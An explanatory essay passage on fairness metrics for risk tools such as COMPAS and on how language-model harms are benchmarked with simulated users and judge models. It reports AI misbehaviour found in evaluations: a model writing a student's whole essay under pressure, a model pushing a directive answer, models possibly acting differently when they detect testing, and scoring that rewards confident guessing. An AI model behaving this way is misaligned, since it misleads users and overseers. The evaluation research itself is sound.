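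Chouldechova showed that simple arithmetic ties the error rates to predictive parity. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, FNR its false negative rate, and PPV the share of flags that are correct. In a group of 1,000 people:

1. 1,000 × p people will reoffend, and the system flags a share (1 − FNR) of them.
2. Each correct flag comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If 80% of flags are correct, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones.
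3. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing by the 1,000 × (1 − p) people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

The 1,000s cancel, which leaves:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that in each of two groups, 80% of a system's flags are correct and it catches 80% of reoffenders. Half of group A will reoffend, but only a fifth of group B will.

| | Group A | Group B |
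|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A person in A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as one in B. If a flag means 30 days in jail, such people in A spend an average of six days in jail, and those in B spend a day and a half. This happens even if nobody who built or used the system was prejudiced. When PPV and FNR are equal across the two groups, the false positive rates can match only if the base rates do, or if the system never flags anyone wrongly.

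Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They asked whether scores can be calibrated in both groups while reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and non-reoffenders do too. Let y be the average score of a group's reoffenders and x the average score of everyone else in it. The group's overall average is then py + (1 − p)x. Calibration makes that average equal to the base rate p, so:

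p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to p = x/(1 − y + x)

Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same base rate p. The only exception is a perfect predictor, which gives every reoffender a 1 and everyone else a 0. The formula then becomes 0/0 and doesn't restrict p.

### What equal error rates would cost

The court could close the gap between the false positive rates of 20% in A and 5% in B in two simple ways. It could flag fewer people in A while keeping 80% of those flags correct. By the identity, A's false positive rate would fall to 5% only if the system caught 20% of A's reoffenders instead of 80%. The court could instead flag more people in B until B's false positive rate reached 20%, which would mean 160 wrong flags. Keeping 80% of B's flags correct would then require 640 correct flags, but only 200 people in B will reoffend. If the system still caught 160 reoffenders,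 half of its flags in B would be wrong.

| | Original system | Flag fewer in A | Flag more in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (A, B) | 20%, 5% | 5%, 5% | 20%, 20% |
| False negative rate (A, B) | 20%, 20% | 80%, 20% | 20%, 20% |
| Share of flags correct (A, B) | 80%, 80% | 80%, 80% | 80%, 50% |
| Wrong predictions out of 2,000 | 280 | 505 | 400 |

The first change leaves 300 more reoffenders in A unflagged. The second flags 120 more people in B who would not have reoffended, without helping anyone in A. Chouldechova calculated the effect of the first change for COMPAS. If Black defendants had the same false positive rate as White defendants and their flags were equally reliable, the tool would miss about 70% of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.

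A partial correction can add far fewer wrong predictions than a full one. Chouldechova suggests that in some cases it may be better to give up predictive parity, for example by using a different cut-off for each group. Suppose the court raises the cut-off for A and drops 60 people, 26 of whom would reoffend. It lowers the cut-off for B and adds 20 people, 5 of whom would reoffend. The false positive rates are now 13% for A and 7% for B, and the number of wrong predictions rises from 280 to 282.

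The objection is that the court now releases people in A with a 43% risk but flags people in B with a 25% risk. In a talk abstract titled *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, the statistician Sharad Goel argues that it is often better to treat people with similar risks alike, and that requiring equal error rates can harm the groups it is meant to protect. In the first change above, for instance, 300 more reoffenders go unflagged, and many of their victims might live in the same neighbourhoods as the people in A.

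Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a system can't come very close to satisfying all their fairness conditions at once unless the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect. The result still allows systems with moderate gaps between groups. Chouldechova found that letting the share of flags that are correct differ even slightly between groups makes a wide range of error rates possible.

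### The case for calibration

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, considers eleven metrics and argues that calibration within groups is the only one that fairness might require. He imagines giving people coins at random and then assigning each person at random to one of two rooms. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor uses that chance as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 50%.

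| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance |
| Heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Share of people predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

Hedden thinks the predictor is plainly fair because it uses the best possible evidence and ignores the rooms. Yet every metric except calibration differs between the rooms, even though their base rates are the same, because Room B has more coins that are hard to predict.

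The example shows that unequal error rates aren't always unfair, but it is less helpful for judging a court. Nobody knows a defendant's true chance of reoffending, and race affects people's lives and records in ways that a randomly assigned room does not. Hedden accepts these differences but replies that one fair case is enough to refute a universal requirement. Critics, in a paper summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, agree with him about universal requirements but argue that equal error rates and similar metrics might still be necessary for some of today's most widely used systems.

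Calibration alone does not guarantee fairness. The hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was well calibrated to cost for both Black and White patients, but it ranked Black patients below White patients who were just as sick. Hedden says only that calibration may be necessary for fairness, and Lippert-Rasmussen doubts even that in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*. He argues that people do not consider a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring to be unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

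### One person, many groups

People who defend calibration often say that it makes a score mean the same thing for everyone. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, replies that it can't do this, because each person belongs to many groups. She imagines a tool that gives a score of 8, meaning an 80% risk, to people in eight groups of equal size. The table shows how many of them actually have the outcome:

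| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

The tool is calibrated by race and age, because the Black, White, younger and older groups all average 80%, but not by sex, because men average 92.5% and women 67.5%. Emily is a 20-year-old White woman with a score of 8. Her risk seems to be 80% if a judge considers only her race, 67.5% if he considers only her sex, and 70% if he considers her race, age and sex together. A judge who knows that the tool is calibrated by race still doesn't know which figure to use, a difficulty philosophers call the reference class problem.

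COMPAS had a similar fault. ProPublica found that 61% of the men COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 48% of the women. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

Engineers can calibrate a tool for more groups, including combinations such as young White women, and Hu accepts that this may improve the tool's predictions. But only a perfect predictor can be calibrated for every group, since anyone could define a group made up of the people it got wrong. She thinks examples like Hedden's hide this problem because the people in them differ only by room.

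Hu's argument counts against the claim that calibration shows what one person's score means, but calibration can still be useful for checking a system. The gap between men and women was a good reason for Broward County to change how it scored women, whatever Emily's true risk was. Hu notes that people who use calibration to look for other kinds of unfairness will probably continue to support it.

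The philosopher Benjamin Eva proposes a looser requirement called base rate tracking, which says the gap between two groups' average scores should equal the gap between their base rates. He describes a tool that is too harsh on older drivers at one score and too lenient at another. The two errors cancel out, so he considers the tool fair to both age groups. Hu objects that this doesn't help an older driver with good credit, who still gets too harsh a score even if older drivers with bad credit get lenient ones.

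Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024) prove in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* that Eva's proposal, base rate tracking, conflicts with equal average scores for people who behave alike, under the same conditions as calibration does. The proposal also assumes that riskier groups should always get higher scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives airport security as a counterexample, since scanning everyone's bags seems fair even though some travellers pose more risk than others.

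### Weighing the cost of errors

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that predictive parity is about what a judge should believe, while fairness is usually about what she should do. What she should do depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a missed reoffender is *c* times as bad as a false alarm. For a person with risk *r* of reoffending, the expected harm is *rc* if the judge doesn't flag them and 1 − *r* if she does. She should therefore flag anyone whose risk is above 1/(1 + *c*), which is 50% if *c* is 1 and 25% if *c* is 3.

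The philosophers Babic and Johnson King think fairness means caring equally about each group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they look at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. COMPAS produced 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, a ratio of about three to two. Among White defendants it produced 349 and 461, or about three to four. This difference could suggest that someone worried more about releasing Black defendants than White ones.

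But the ratio can differ between groups even when a court uses the same *c* for both. Suppose the court flags everyone with a risk above 50%. In a group whose members all have a 60% risk, it flags everyone, so its only errors are false alarms. In a group whose members all have a 40% risk, it flags no one, so its only errors are misses. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness but not as unfairness itself. Equal ratios don't rule out a problem either. Groups A and B each had one false alarm for every miss, yet their false positive rates were 20% and 5%.

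Robert Long, another philosopher, also thinks the harm from errors should count equally for each group, but he argues that this may require different cut-offs. Suppose jail does twice as much harm to members of one group because they are more likely to lose their jobs. If *c* is 3 for everyone else, it is 1.5 for them, and their cut-off rises from 25% to 40%.

On this view, whether error rates are fair can depend on how the predictions are used. COMPAS's higher false positive rate for Black defendants seems unfair if being flagged leads to jail, but much less so if it leads to services that help the person.

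Hedden would say that in such cases the decision may be unfair but the prediction is not. He allows that courts might use different cut-offs for different groups, so he and Long may agree about what a court should do. Other researchers showed that a developer can calibrate the scores and separately equalize the error rates of the decisions based on them, but it follows from Chouldechova's identity that those decisions still fail predictive parity. A US court might also worry that race-specific cut-offs are illegal, though Hellman argues that the law restricts them less than many people assume.

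### Unjust backgrounds

Seth Lazar and Jake Stone think fairness also depends on why a system works badly for some people. They call a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and someone could improve it for that group without unreasonably worsening its predictions for others. They argue that people who use such a model reinforce the injustice that made it less accurate.

COMPAS does better on this test than on ProPublica's. By ProPublica's counts, its predictions were right for 64% of Black defendants and 67% of White defendants. Whether that gap is unfair would depend on whether Northpointe could have reduced it.

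Equal accuracy may not be enough for fairness. Living in a poor neighbourhood predicts both reoffending and missed loan payments, so people there who would repay a loan struggle to prove they are exceptions. The philosopher David Gray Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness". A calibrated model can be accurate because it picks up patterns like this one. The handbook chapter *Fairness* accepts calibration as a form of fairness but argues that other values of justice should come first when a society's institutions are unjust. For example, it suggests replacing cut-offs with weighted lotteries, which would give people with low scores some chance of a loan.

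Buijsman starts from John Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. A developer would identify the most vulnerable group and choose the metric that affects that group most. This works well for lending, where the priority is to prevent loans that poor borrowers can't repay. It is less helpful for a criminal court, because the people wrongly jailed and the victims of reoffenders the court fails to identify may both be poor.

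Hedden suggests that when the injustice lies in society, the best remedy may be to change society, for example through tax or criminal justice reform, and leave the algorithm alone. Those reforms might well do more good than a new cut-off, but the cut-off is the only one of these things a judge can change in time for a bail hearing tomorrow.

### What the impossibility result leaves open

Ben Green and Lily Hu argued in 2018 that people had concluded too much from the theorem. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they said that treating a conflict between statistics as a general impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory".

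Under the theorem, no vendor can keep a promise to provide both predictive parity and equal error rates when groups' base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. This matters to anyone who buys or regulates a risk tool, but it does not prove that courts must be unfair. The theorem takes the base rates and the tool's errors as given, while governments can try to change the conditions that make base rates differ. Courts can also make errors less harmful, for example by offering flagged defendants help instead of jailing them.

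The conflict would remain even if courts stopped using the software. Kleinberg and colleagues note that their proof covers any method of assigning risk, including human judgement. A judge who relies on instinct makes the same trade-offs, but nobody can look up her cut-off. Human discretion can also add its own disparities. Albright (2019, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy) found that judges were more likely to override a recommendation based on risk scores and impose cash bail when the defendant was Black. An audit of the scores alone would miss this disparity, so exposing it requires applying the metrics to the judges' decisions too.

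*Algorithmic Fairness and the Situated Dynamics of Justice* (Fazelpour, Lipton and Danks) distinguishes two uses of a fairness metric. Investigators can use it as a diagnosis, treating an unequal rate as a reason to look for a cause, such as biased policing or badly chosen data. Engineers can use it as a target, but they can equalize the rates without fixing the cause, and the disparity that would have prompted an investigation then disappears. Two models can also have identical error rates in every group but make mistakes about different people. The paper adds that engineers test these metrics on old data, while a system in use can change how people behave and what later data look like.

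### Whether fairness costs accuracy

Both simple ways of equalizing the false positive rates for groups A and B produced more wrong predictions. Buijsman thinks this happens because a fairness metric forces a system to ignore real differences between groups, such as differences in income. His explanation has some merit if the labels and data are fixed, because a model that is already as accurate as possible can't become more accurate when engineers add a restriction, and often becomes less accurate.

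*The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI* (Cofone, 2025) argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Sometimes several models are about equally accurate, and one may be fairer than the others. Some metrics also require a model to be accurate about each group. If better information about group A let a developer cut that group's wrong flags from 100 to 25 without missing more reoffenders, both groups would have the same error rates and nobody would be worse off. Hellman notes that improving a system's overall accuracy lessens the unfairness that concerns her.

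Cofone mainly argues that accuracy depends on the label, which someone has to choose. In the hospital study, changing the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients whom the model selected. The change would make the model fairer and better at predicting illness, so the hospital would be trading accuracy for fairness only if it measured accuracy by cost.

Crime data have the same problem, because they leave out reoffenders whom the police never catch. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, American police solved only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015.

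Suppose half the people in each of groups A and B reoffend, but police catch all the reoffenders in A and only 40% of those in B. The records would show base rates of 50% and 20%, as in the earlier example. The system flags only 200 people in B, so it must miss at least 300 of the 500 who reoffend. Its false negative rate there is at least 60%, although the rate calculated from the records is 20%. Treating the two groups more alike could therefore improve the system's predictions of reoffending while making its predictions of arrests less accurate.

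Equalizing error rates can still reduce accuracy if the labels are right and the base rates really do differ. Anyone who reports this trade-off should say which label they used and check the result against another measure of the same construct. Obermeyer and colleagues could make this check because they had health records as well as bills. The check is much harder for reoffending, because an unsolved crime leaves no record of who committed it.

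## Scoring the harmfulness of language-model answers

To score how harmful a language model is, researchers usually choose which harms to look for, write or simulate conversations in which those harms could occur, grade the model's answers and average the grades. The graders may be people or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. A chatbot's answer leaves no record, such as an arrest record or hospital bill, that researchers can check it against.

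### How ImpactBench produces a score

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tests how ten models treat the people who use them. A benchmark is a shared test for comparing models, and ImpactBench combines criteria from 26 of them. Some criteria came from existing benchmarks and others from an open call to researchers and organizations.

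A language model turned the criteria into 809 metrics, which the team's experts revised. Of these, 460 describe desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to examine their own reasoning, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as excessive flattery. The metrics cover some subjects far more than others. 149 came from one Stanford list of chatbot harms, while only seven concern environmental information.

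Another model wrote three scenarios for each metric, each with a teenage and an adult version. Testing ten models on these scenarios produced 48,540 conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user for up to six exchanges, with hidden instructions to push the tested model towards failure. In one scenario, a learner can't choose between a design course and a programming course and demands a recommendation. A good answer still invites the learner to weigh the options.

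The judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then decided whether the behaviour had occurred. The team did not tell it whether the behaviour was good or bad. A tested model passed if it showed a desirable behaviour or avoided a harmful one, so slight and serious lapses counted the same.

Models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for it, but they avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. Pass rates also varied much more between models for avoiding harm (29.8% to 68.4%) than for being helpful (59.2% to 75.1%). The models did best on privacy and security and worst on learning. When a simulated student with a deadline kept pressing, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the whole essay and called it "ready to paste in", though it refused to invent citations.

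The 68.7% and 53.1% figures come from tests of different behaviours, so the gap between them does not prove that avoiding harm is harder than being helpful. Some tests may also be faulty. Every model failed every test for harmful intrusion into users' planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to audit the grading instructions before attributing these failures to the models alone.

### What simulated conversations can show

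No real users took part in these conversations, so the scores measure hazards rather than harms. For example, passing a test of supporting independence does not show that a model has made anyone more independent.

Simulation lets researchers put every model under similar pressure, which they can't do with records of real chats. It can also show where a conversation goes wrong. A simulated user asked GPT-5.6 Terra for help deciding whether to move for a job. The model first offered a way to compare the options. When the user became frustrated, the model wrote "Turn down this offer", and when the user questioned that, it went back to discussing trade-offs. A grader who read only the first or last answer would have missed the failure.

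The failure rate could overstate how often people meet harmful behaviour in ordinary use. Reviewers judged that the simulated user had applied significant or extreme pressure in 71% of a sample of conversations, and most people do not try to make the model fail. The rate could also miss some of the worst effects, because six exchanges are too few to reveal dependence or lost skills that develop over months.

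Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. The team tested the models through programming interfaces, but finished products may add their own instructions and safeguards. To connect the scores to harm, researchers would have to follow real users and estimate how they would have fared without the model or with a different one.

### Whether judge models grade reliably

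People could not easily grade 48,540 conversations, so the results depend on the judge model. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues asked 19 outside experts to grade a sample. The judge model's grade matched the experts' majority grade in 83.3% of cases.

Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

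Kappa is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Here the observed agreement was 83.3% and kappa was 0.667, which implies that chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, since (0.833 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.667. A judge that calls every answer safe will have a kappa of 0, even if it agrees with the experts most of the time.

Two other checks support using judge models to grade safety. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched the manual safety verdict in 269 of 300 conversations. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two judge models with human graders on 80 examples. For final answers, the models' severity ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the human ratings, slightly higher than the 0.78 between human graders.

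Judge models agree less with human graders on vaguer qualities. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) compared three judge models with human graders on answers to users who were deluded or distressed. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was between 0.74 and 0.86 on safety, but between 0.17 and 0.57 on empathy. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also found that how much judges disagree depends on the criterion and the type of harm.

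People often disagree about vague qualities. When several experts graded ImpactBench conversations as pass, borderline or fail, pairs of them agreed 73% of the time on whether a model had corrected a user's false sense of intimacy, but only 44% of the time on whether it had guided a learner step by step. Some also doubted that feeling close to an AI is always harmful, and a better judge model would not resolve that doubt.

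Judges can also agree with one another and all be too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four judge models graded 50 medical answers, and all four approved more than the stricter clinician did. The human raters also disagreed, approving 52%, 54% and 70% of the answers. A hospital that relied on the judges would think the system safer than the strictest rater did, and it couldn't use the agreement figures to determine which rater was right.

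The same study found that a model's apparent safety can change when the judge comes from the same company. This is a concern for ImpactBench because GPT-5.6 Luna graded all ten models, including itself. Luna and another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, took the top two places. That ranking may be accurate, but regrading the conversations with another company's model would be a useful check.

### When people disagree about what is harmful

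*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) studies disagreement between graders, which researchers often treat as noise and average away. In the study, 100 people in the United States rated 150 requests to an AI assistant from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Raters had to assume that the assistant would give a helpful and accurate answer.

To find borderline requests, the team took 5,692 existing requests and had a language model write 11 versions of each, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. A program then selected 150, favouring the middle of the range while keeping a variety of subjects. The team also added a few clear-cut requests for comparison, of which the plainly harmful ones averaged 92 and the plainly benign ones 7.

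People disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper-middle of the range. One of the most divisive was a question about which objects academic papers most often mention in cases of self-harm. Either a nurse or someone in danger might ask it.

Features of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while traits of the raters explained 2%, or 7% when the researchers also considered combinations of traits. People gave higher ratings to requests involving harm to children, self-harm or crime than to those involving psychological or social harm. People who had seen more abuse online tended to give higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people tended to give lower ones. These patterns are too weak for a company to reliably guess from a demographic profile what a user finds harmful.

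An average hides how much people disagree. A request averages 50 if everyone rates it 50, or if half the raters choose 0 and half choose 100. To measure how much information is lost, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to predict individual people's ratings of 50 requests. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points when it had seen the same person's ratings of the other 100 requests, and by 25.4 when it had seen only the group's averages. WildGuard, a specialized safety filter that labels requests as safe or unsafe, was off by 40.3, slightly worse than random guessing.

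Li and colleagues see this as a reason to adapt safety systems to individual users. That makes sense for edgy jokes, where the person who might take offence is the reader, but much less sense for requests about weapons, because a user's own tolerance should not decide a risk that other people bear. A company needs one rule for such requests, but it can publish the spread of ratings next to the average to show how contested the rule is.

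### Why practitioners leave published tests unused

Some of the most disputed harms are representational harms, which occur when a system demeans a social group, portrays it less favourably than others or ignores its existence. Researchers have published many datasets and tests for them. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job is to evaluate systems built on language models. At most one or two of them used any given published test.

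Many of the 12 doubted that the tests were valid. One found that many examples in a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detection merely contained words about gender. Half were uneasy about public tests because the questions might have been in a model's training data. All 12 had rejected tests that did not fit their product. A general list of racial stereotypes, for example, may have little to do with what a workplace assistant writes.

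Scores were also hard to interpret. One interviewee said that "you end up with a number" and must then decide when it becomes a problem. Some interviewees gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix, which could leave the hardest problems unmeasured.

Even a good test could go unused. Some companies could not send customers' data to outside tools, and others could not use a dataset because of its licence. One employer wanted about 30 cases that must never fail, but it wasn't clear how to select them from a large benchmark.

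Harvey and colleagues got one interview from unsolicited emails to 73 people, so they warn that their participants may have had more trouble than most. Their study identifies obstacles but can't show how common they are. A separate review of 445 benchmarks gives some support to the complaints about validity. According to Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, it found that 22% never defined what they claimed to measure and only 16% used statistical tests to check the benchmark.

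Harvey and colleagues advise test designers to define the harm before choosing how to measure it. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, propose a way to do this for unfairness. The designer must specify the harm or benefit at stake, what would justify treating people differently and what would not. A system is fair if

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

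Here b is the harm or benefit, d is the factor that justifies a difference, and s and s′ are any two groups that differ only in ways that should not matter. F is the distribution of b, meaning how likely each level of harm or benefit is. For a chatbot that answers health questions, b might be whether it tells someone to see a doctor, d the person's symptoms, and s their dialect. People with the same symptoms should then have the same chance of getting that advice, whatever their dialect.

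Some of the fairness metrics for predictors are special cases of this formula. If b is being flagged and d is whether a defendant reoffends, the formula requires equal error rates. If nothing justifies a difference, it requires equal selection rates. Truong and colleagues do not say what should count as d in a given case, and they acknowledge that people will disagree. Their method requires the designer to write down the choice so that others can dispute it.

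### Why accuracy rewards guessing

A language model can also do harm by confidently stating something false, which is called a hallucination. Researchers usually test for this by asking questions with known answers and scoring the model's accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this way of scoring encourages hallucination. In one example of hallucination, they asked a model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

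Under accuracy scoring, a right answer scores one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero. If a model's guess has a 25% chance of being right, guessing therefore scores 0.25 points on average, more than "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead loses a point, the same guess scores 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average, and "I don't know" scores higher.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 out of 100 questions without guessing. Model A answers "I don't know" to the other 40. Model B guesses and gets 10 of them right.

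| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong | 0 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 70% |
| Points, if each error costs one | 60 | 40 |

A developer who chose by accuracy would pick the model that made 30 false statements.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They doubt that adding separate tests for hallucination will help much while the main tests keep rewarding guesses. They would instead have existing tests tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error. A model that is right with probability p then gains on average by answering only when

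p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, which simplifies to p > t

The penalty is one point when the threshold t is 50% and nine points when t is 90%. Kalai and colleagues say the penalty would ideally reflect the harm a wrong answer does. But that harm depends on the question and on who is asking, so they settle for stating the threshold openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that giving models a moderate reward for "I don't know" during training significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, especially in larger models. Too generous a reward, however, could teach a model never to answer. Such a model would make no errors, but it would be no use to someone asking whether a child has swallowed something poisonous.

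*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that a program that checks answers against a list of accepted ones may reject a valid answer that the list omits. A penalty for errors would then lower the model's score for a correct answer.

### The case for imperfect shared tests

Defenders of these benchmarks can accept most of the criticisms and still want outsiders to run the benchmarks, because without a shared test, a parent or regulator has to rely on what each company reports about its own models.

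A judge model that makes mistakes can still rank other models correctly. Suppose a judge gets one conversation in six wrong, whichever model it is grading and whether the right grade is a pass or a fail. A model that should pass 90% of the time would score 76.7%, because the judge would pass five sixths of the conversations that should pass and one sixth of those that should fail. A model that should pass 60% of the time would score 56.7%. Both scores are too low and the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 20, but the better model still scores higher. The ranking can be wrong if the judge is more lenient towards some models than others, so checking for uneven leniency may matter more than raising the judge's overall agreement with the correct grades.

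The same reasoning applies to successive versions of one model. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that repeating the tests could reveal which behaviours have improved and which have got worse. The scenarios, simulated user and judge must stay the same, because a stricter judge, for example, could make an unchanged model look more harmful. This requirement conflicts with the tailored tests Harvey's interviewees wanted, since companies that each adapt a test to their own product can't compare their results directly.

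Large differences are also more trustworthy than small ones. ImpactBench normally gives every conversation equal weight, so a benchmark with many metrics counts for more than one with few. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues recalculated the scores with equal weight for each benchmark. The table shows how often five of the ten models avoided harmful behaviour, with their ranks among all ten:

| Model | Equal weight per conversation | Equal weight per benchmark |
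|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.4% (1st) | 63.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.3% (2nd) | 58.5% (4th) |
| Grok 4.6 | 64.3% (3rd) | 58.6% (3rd) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.6% (4th) | 59.3% (2nd) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.8% (10th) | 25.8% (10th) |

Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 swap places, although none of their answers changed. DeepSeek V4 Flash comes last either way, by a wide margin. A school could reasonably use the overall score to rule out DeepSeek, but not to choose between Luna and Sonnet. For that choice, it would do better to compare their scores on the behaviours it cares about. For example, a school worried mainly about pupils becoming emotionally dependent on a chatbot might prefer Claude Sonnet 5, which scored best of the ten models at avoiding behaviours that encourage this.

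## Putting different harms on one scale

A chatbot may score well on emotional dependence and badly on privacy, so a school that wants an overall ranking has to decide how much of one harm equals how much of the other. Setting a threshold is the simplest example of such a comparison, since anyone who does it compares two harms, intentionally or not.

### What a threshold implies

Hellman's rule turns a ratio of harms into a threshold. If a miss is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, a judge should act when the risk is above 1/(1 + *c*). The rule also works backwards, so a threshold t reveals the ratio behind it:

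t = 1/(1 + *c*), which rearranges to *c* = (1 − t)/t

*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* describes a man who would choose a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. Since 0.8/0.2 = 4, he is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The ratio would be 19 at a threshold of 5% and 1 at a threshold of 50%.

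Working backwards is useful to outsiders, who may be able to find out a hospital's threshold but rarely hear anyone there state a ratio.

Medical researchers use the implied ratio to score predictors. To calculate a system's "net benefit", they multiply the number of false positives by t/(1 − t), where t is the threshold, subtract the result from the number of true positives, and divide by the number of patients. In the opening illness example, System B found 15 sick people among 1,000 and raised 45 false alarms. At a threshold of 20%, each false alarm counts a quarter as much as a sick person found, so B's score is 15 − 11.25, or 3.75 per 1,000. At 25% the same flags score zero, and at 50% the score is negative, meaning they do more harm than good.

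Accuracy also has a built-in ratio between harms. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, show that scoring by accuracy amounts to treating false positives and false negatives as equally bad. A court that chose a tool by its accuracy would be treating wrongful imprisonment as no worse than wrongful release. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common metric at two of them.

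People who can't agree on one ratio may still agree on a range. Flores and colleagues offer a score that averages a system's errors over a chosen range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. This reduces the disagreement, though someone still has to choose where the range starts and ends.

### How much evidence is enough

Philosophers have a similar argument about when to accept a scientific hypothesis. Douglas explains in *Inductive Risk and Values* that inductive risk is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. This risk is why Rudner claims that scientists must weigh how serious a mistake would be. A drug company needs to be surer that its product contains no lethal dose of a toxin than a factory needs to be that its belt buckles are sound. If selling a poisonous batch is 999 times as bad as throwing away a safe one, the company should sell only when the chance that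 the batch is safe exceeds 99.9%.

*Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* (Karaca, 2021) recounts the example Jeffrey gave in reply, in which a doctor is about to vaccinate a child and a vet is about to give a monkey the same vaccine. The doctor and the vet need different degrees of certainty that the vaccine contains no active polio virus, so the scientist should give them a probability and let each decide.

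Karaca argues that this division of labour breaks down in machine learning, because developers need to decide how serious each kind of error is while they are building a model. How far he is right depends on the training method. A developer who penalizes missed cancers more heavily than false alarms during training decides how the two errors are weighted for every hospital that buys the model. Training the model to give well-calibrated probabilities leaves much more of that decision to the hospital, as Jeffrey wanted.

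Even then, the developer needs a way to score the probabilities. Flores and colleagues show that the squared-error penalty gives equal weight to every threshold between 0 and 1. Log loss, another common penalty, gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1, where one error is far worse than the other. If one model is better for cautious patients and another for everyone else, the choice of penalty can determine which model scores better.

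### Comparing jail with crime

American courts have to compare very different harms when they decide whether to jail someone before trial. Constitutional law allows detention when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the person's interest in liberty, but it doesn't specify how to weigh them. Stevenson and Mayson's *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* uses a survey to compare the two harms.

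Economists often ask people how much they would pay to avoid a harm, but the answers depend on how rich people are. Stevenson and Mayson left money out. In UVA Law's *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a podcast episode, Stevenson describes the steps:

1. Respondents listed what would be hard about being in jail and about being the victim of a crime.
2. They chose between the two, for example between a month in jail and a burglary. The researchers then varied the length of the jail stay.
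3. They stated how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime.

All the questions were about the respondents themselves. Stevenson thought that people asked about a stranger facing jail would assume he had done something bad and discount his suffering.

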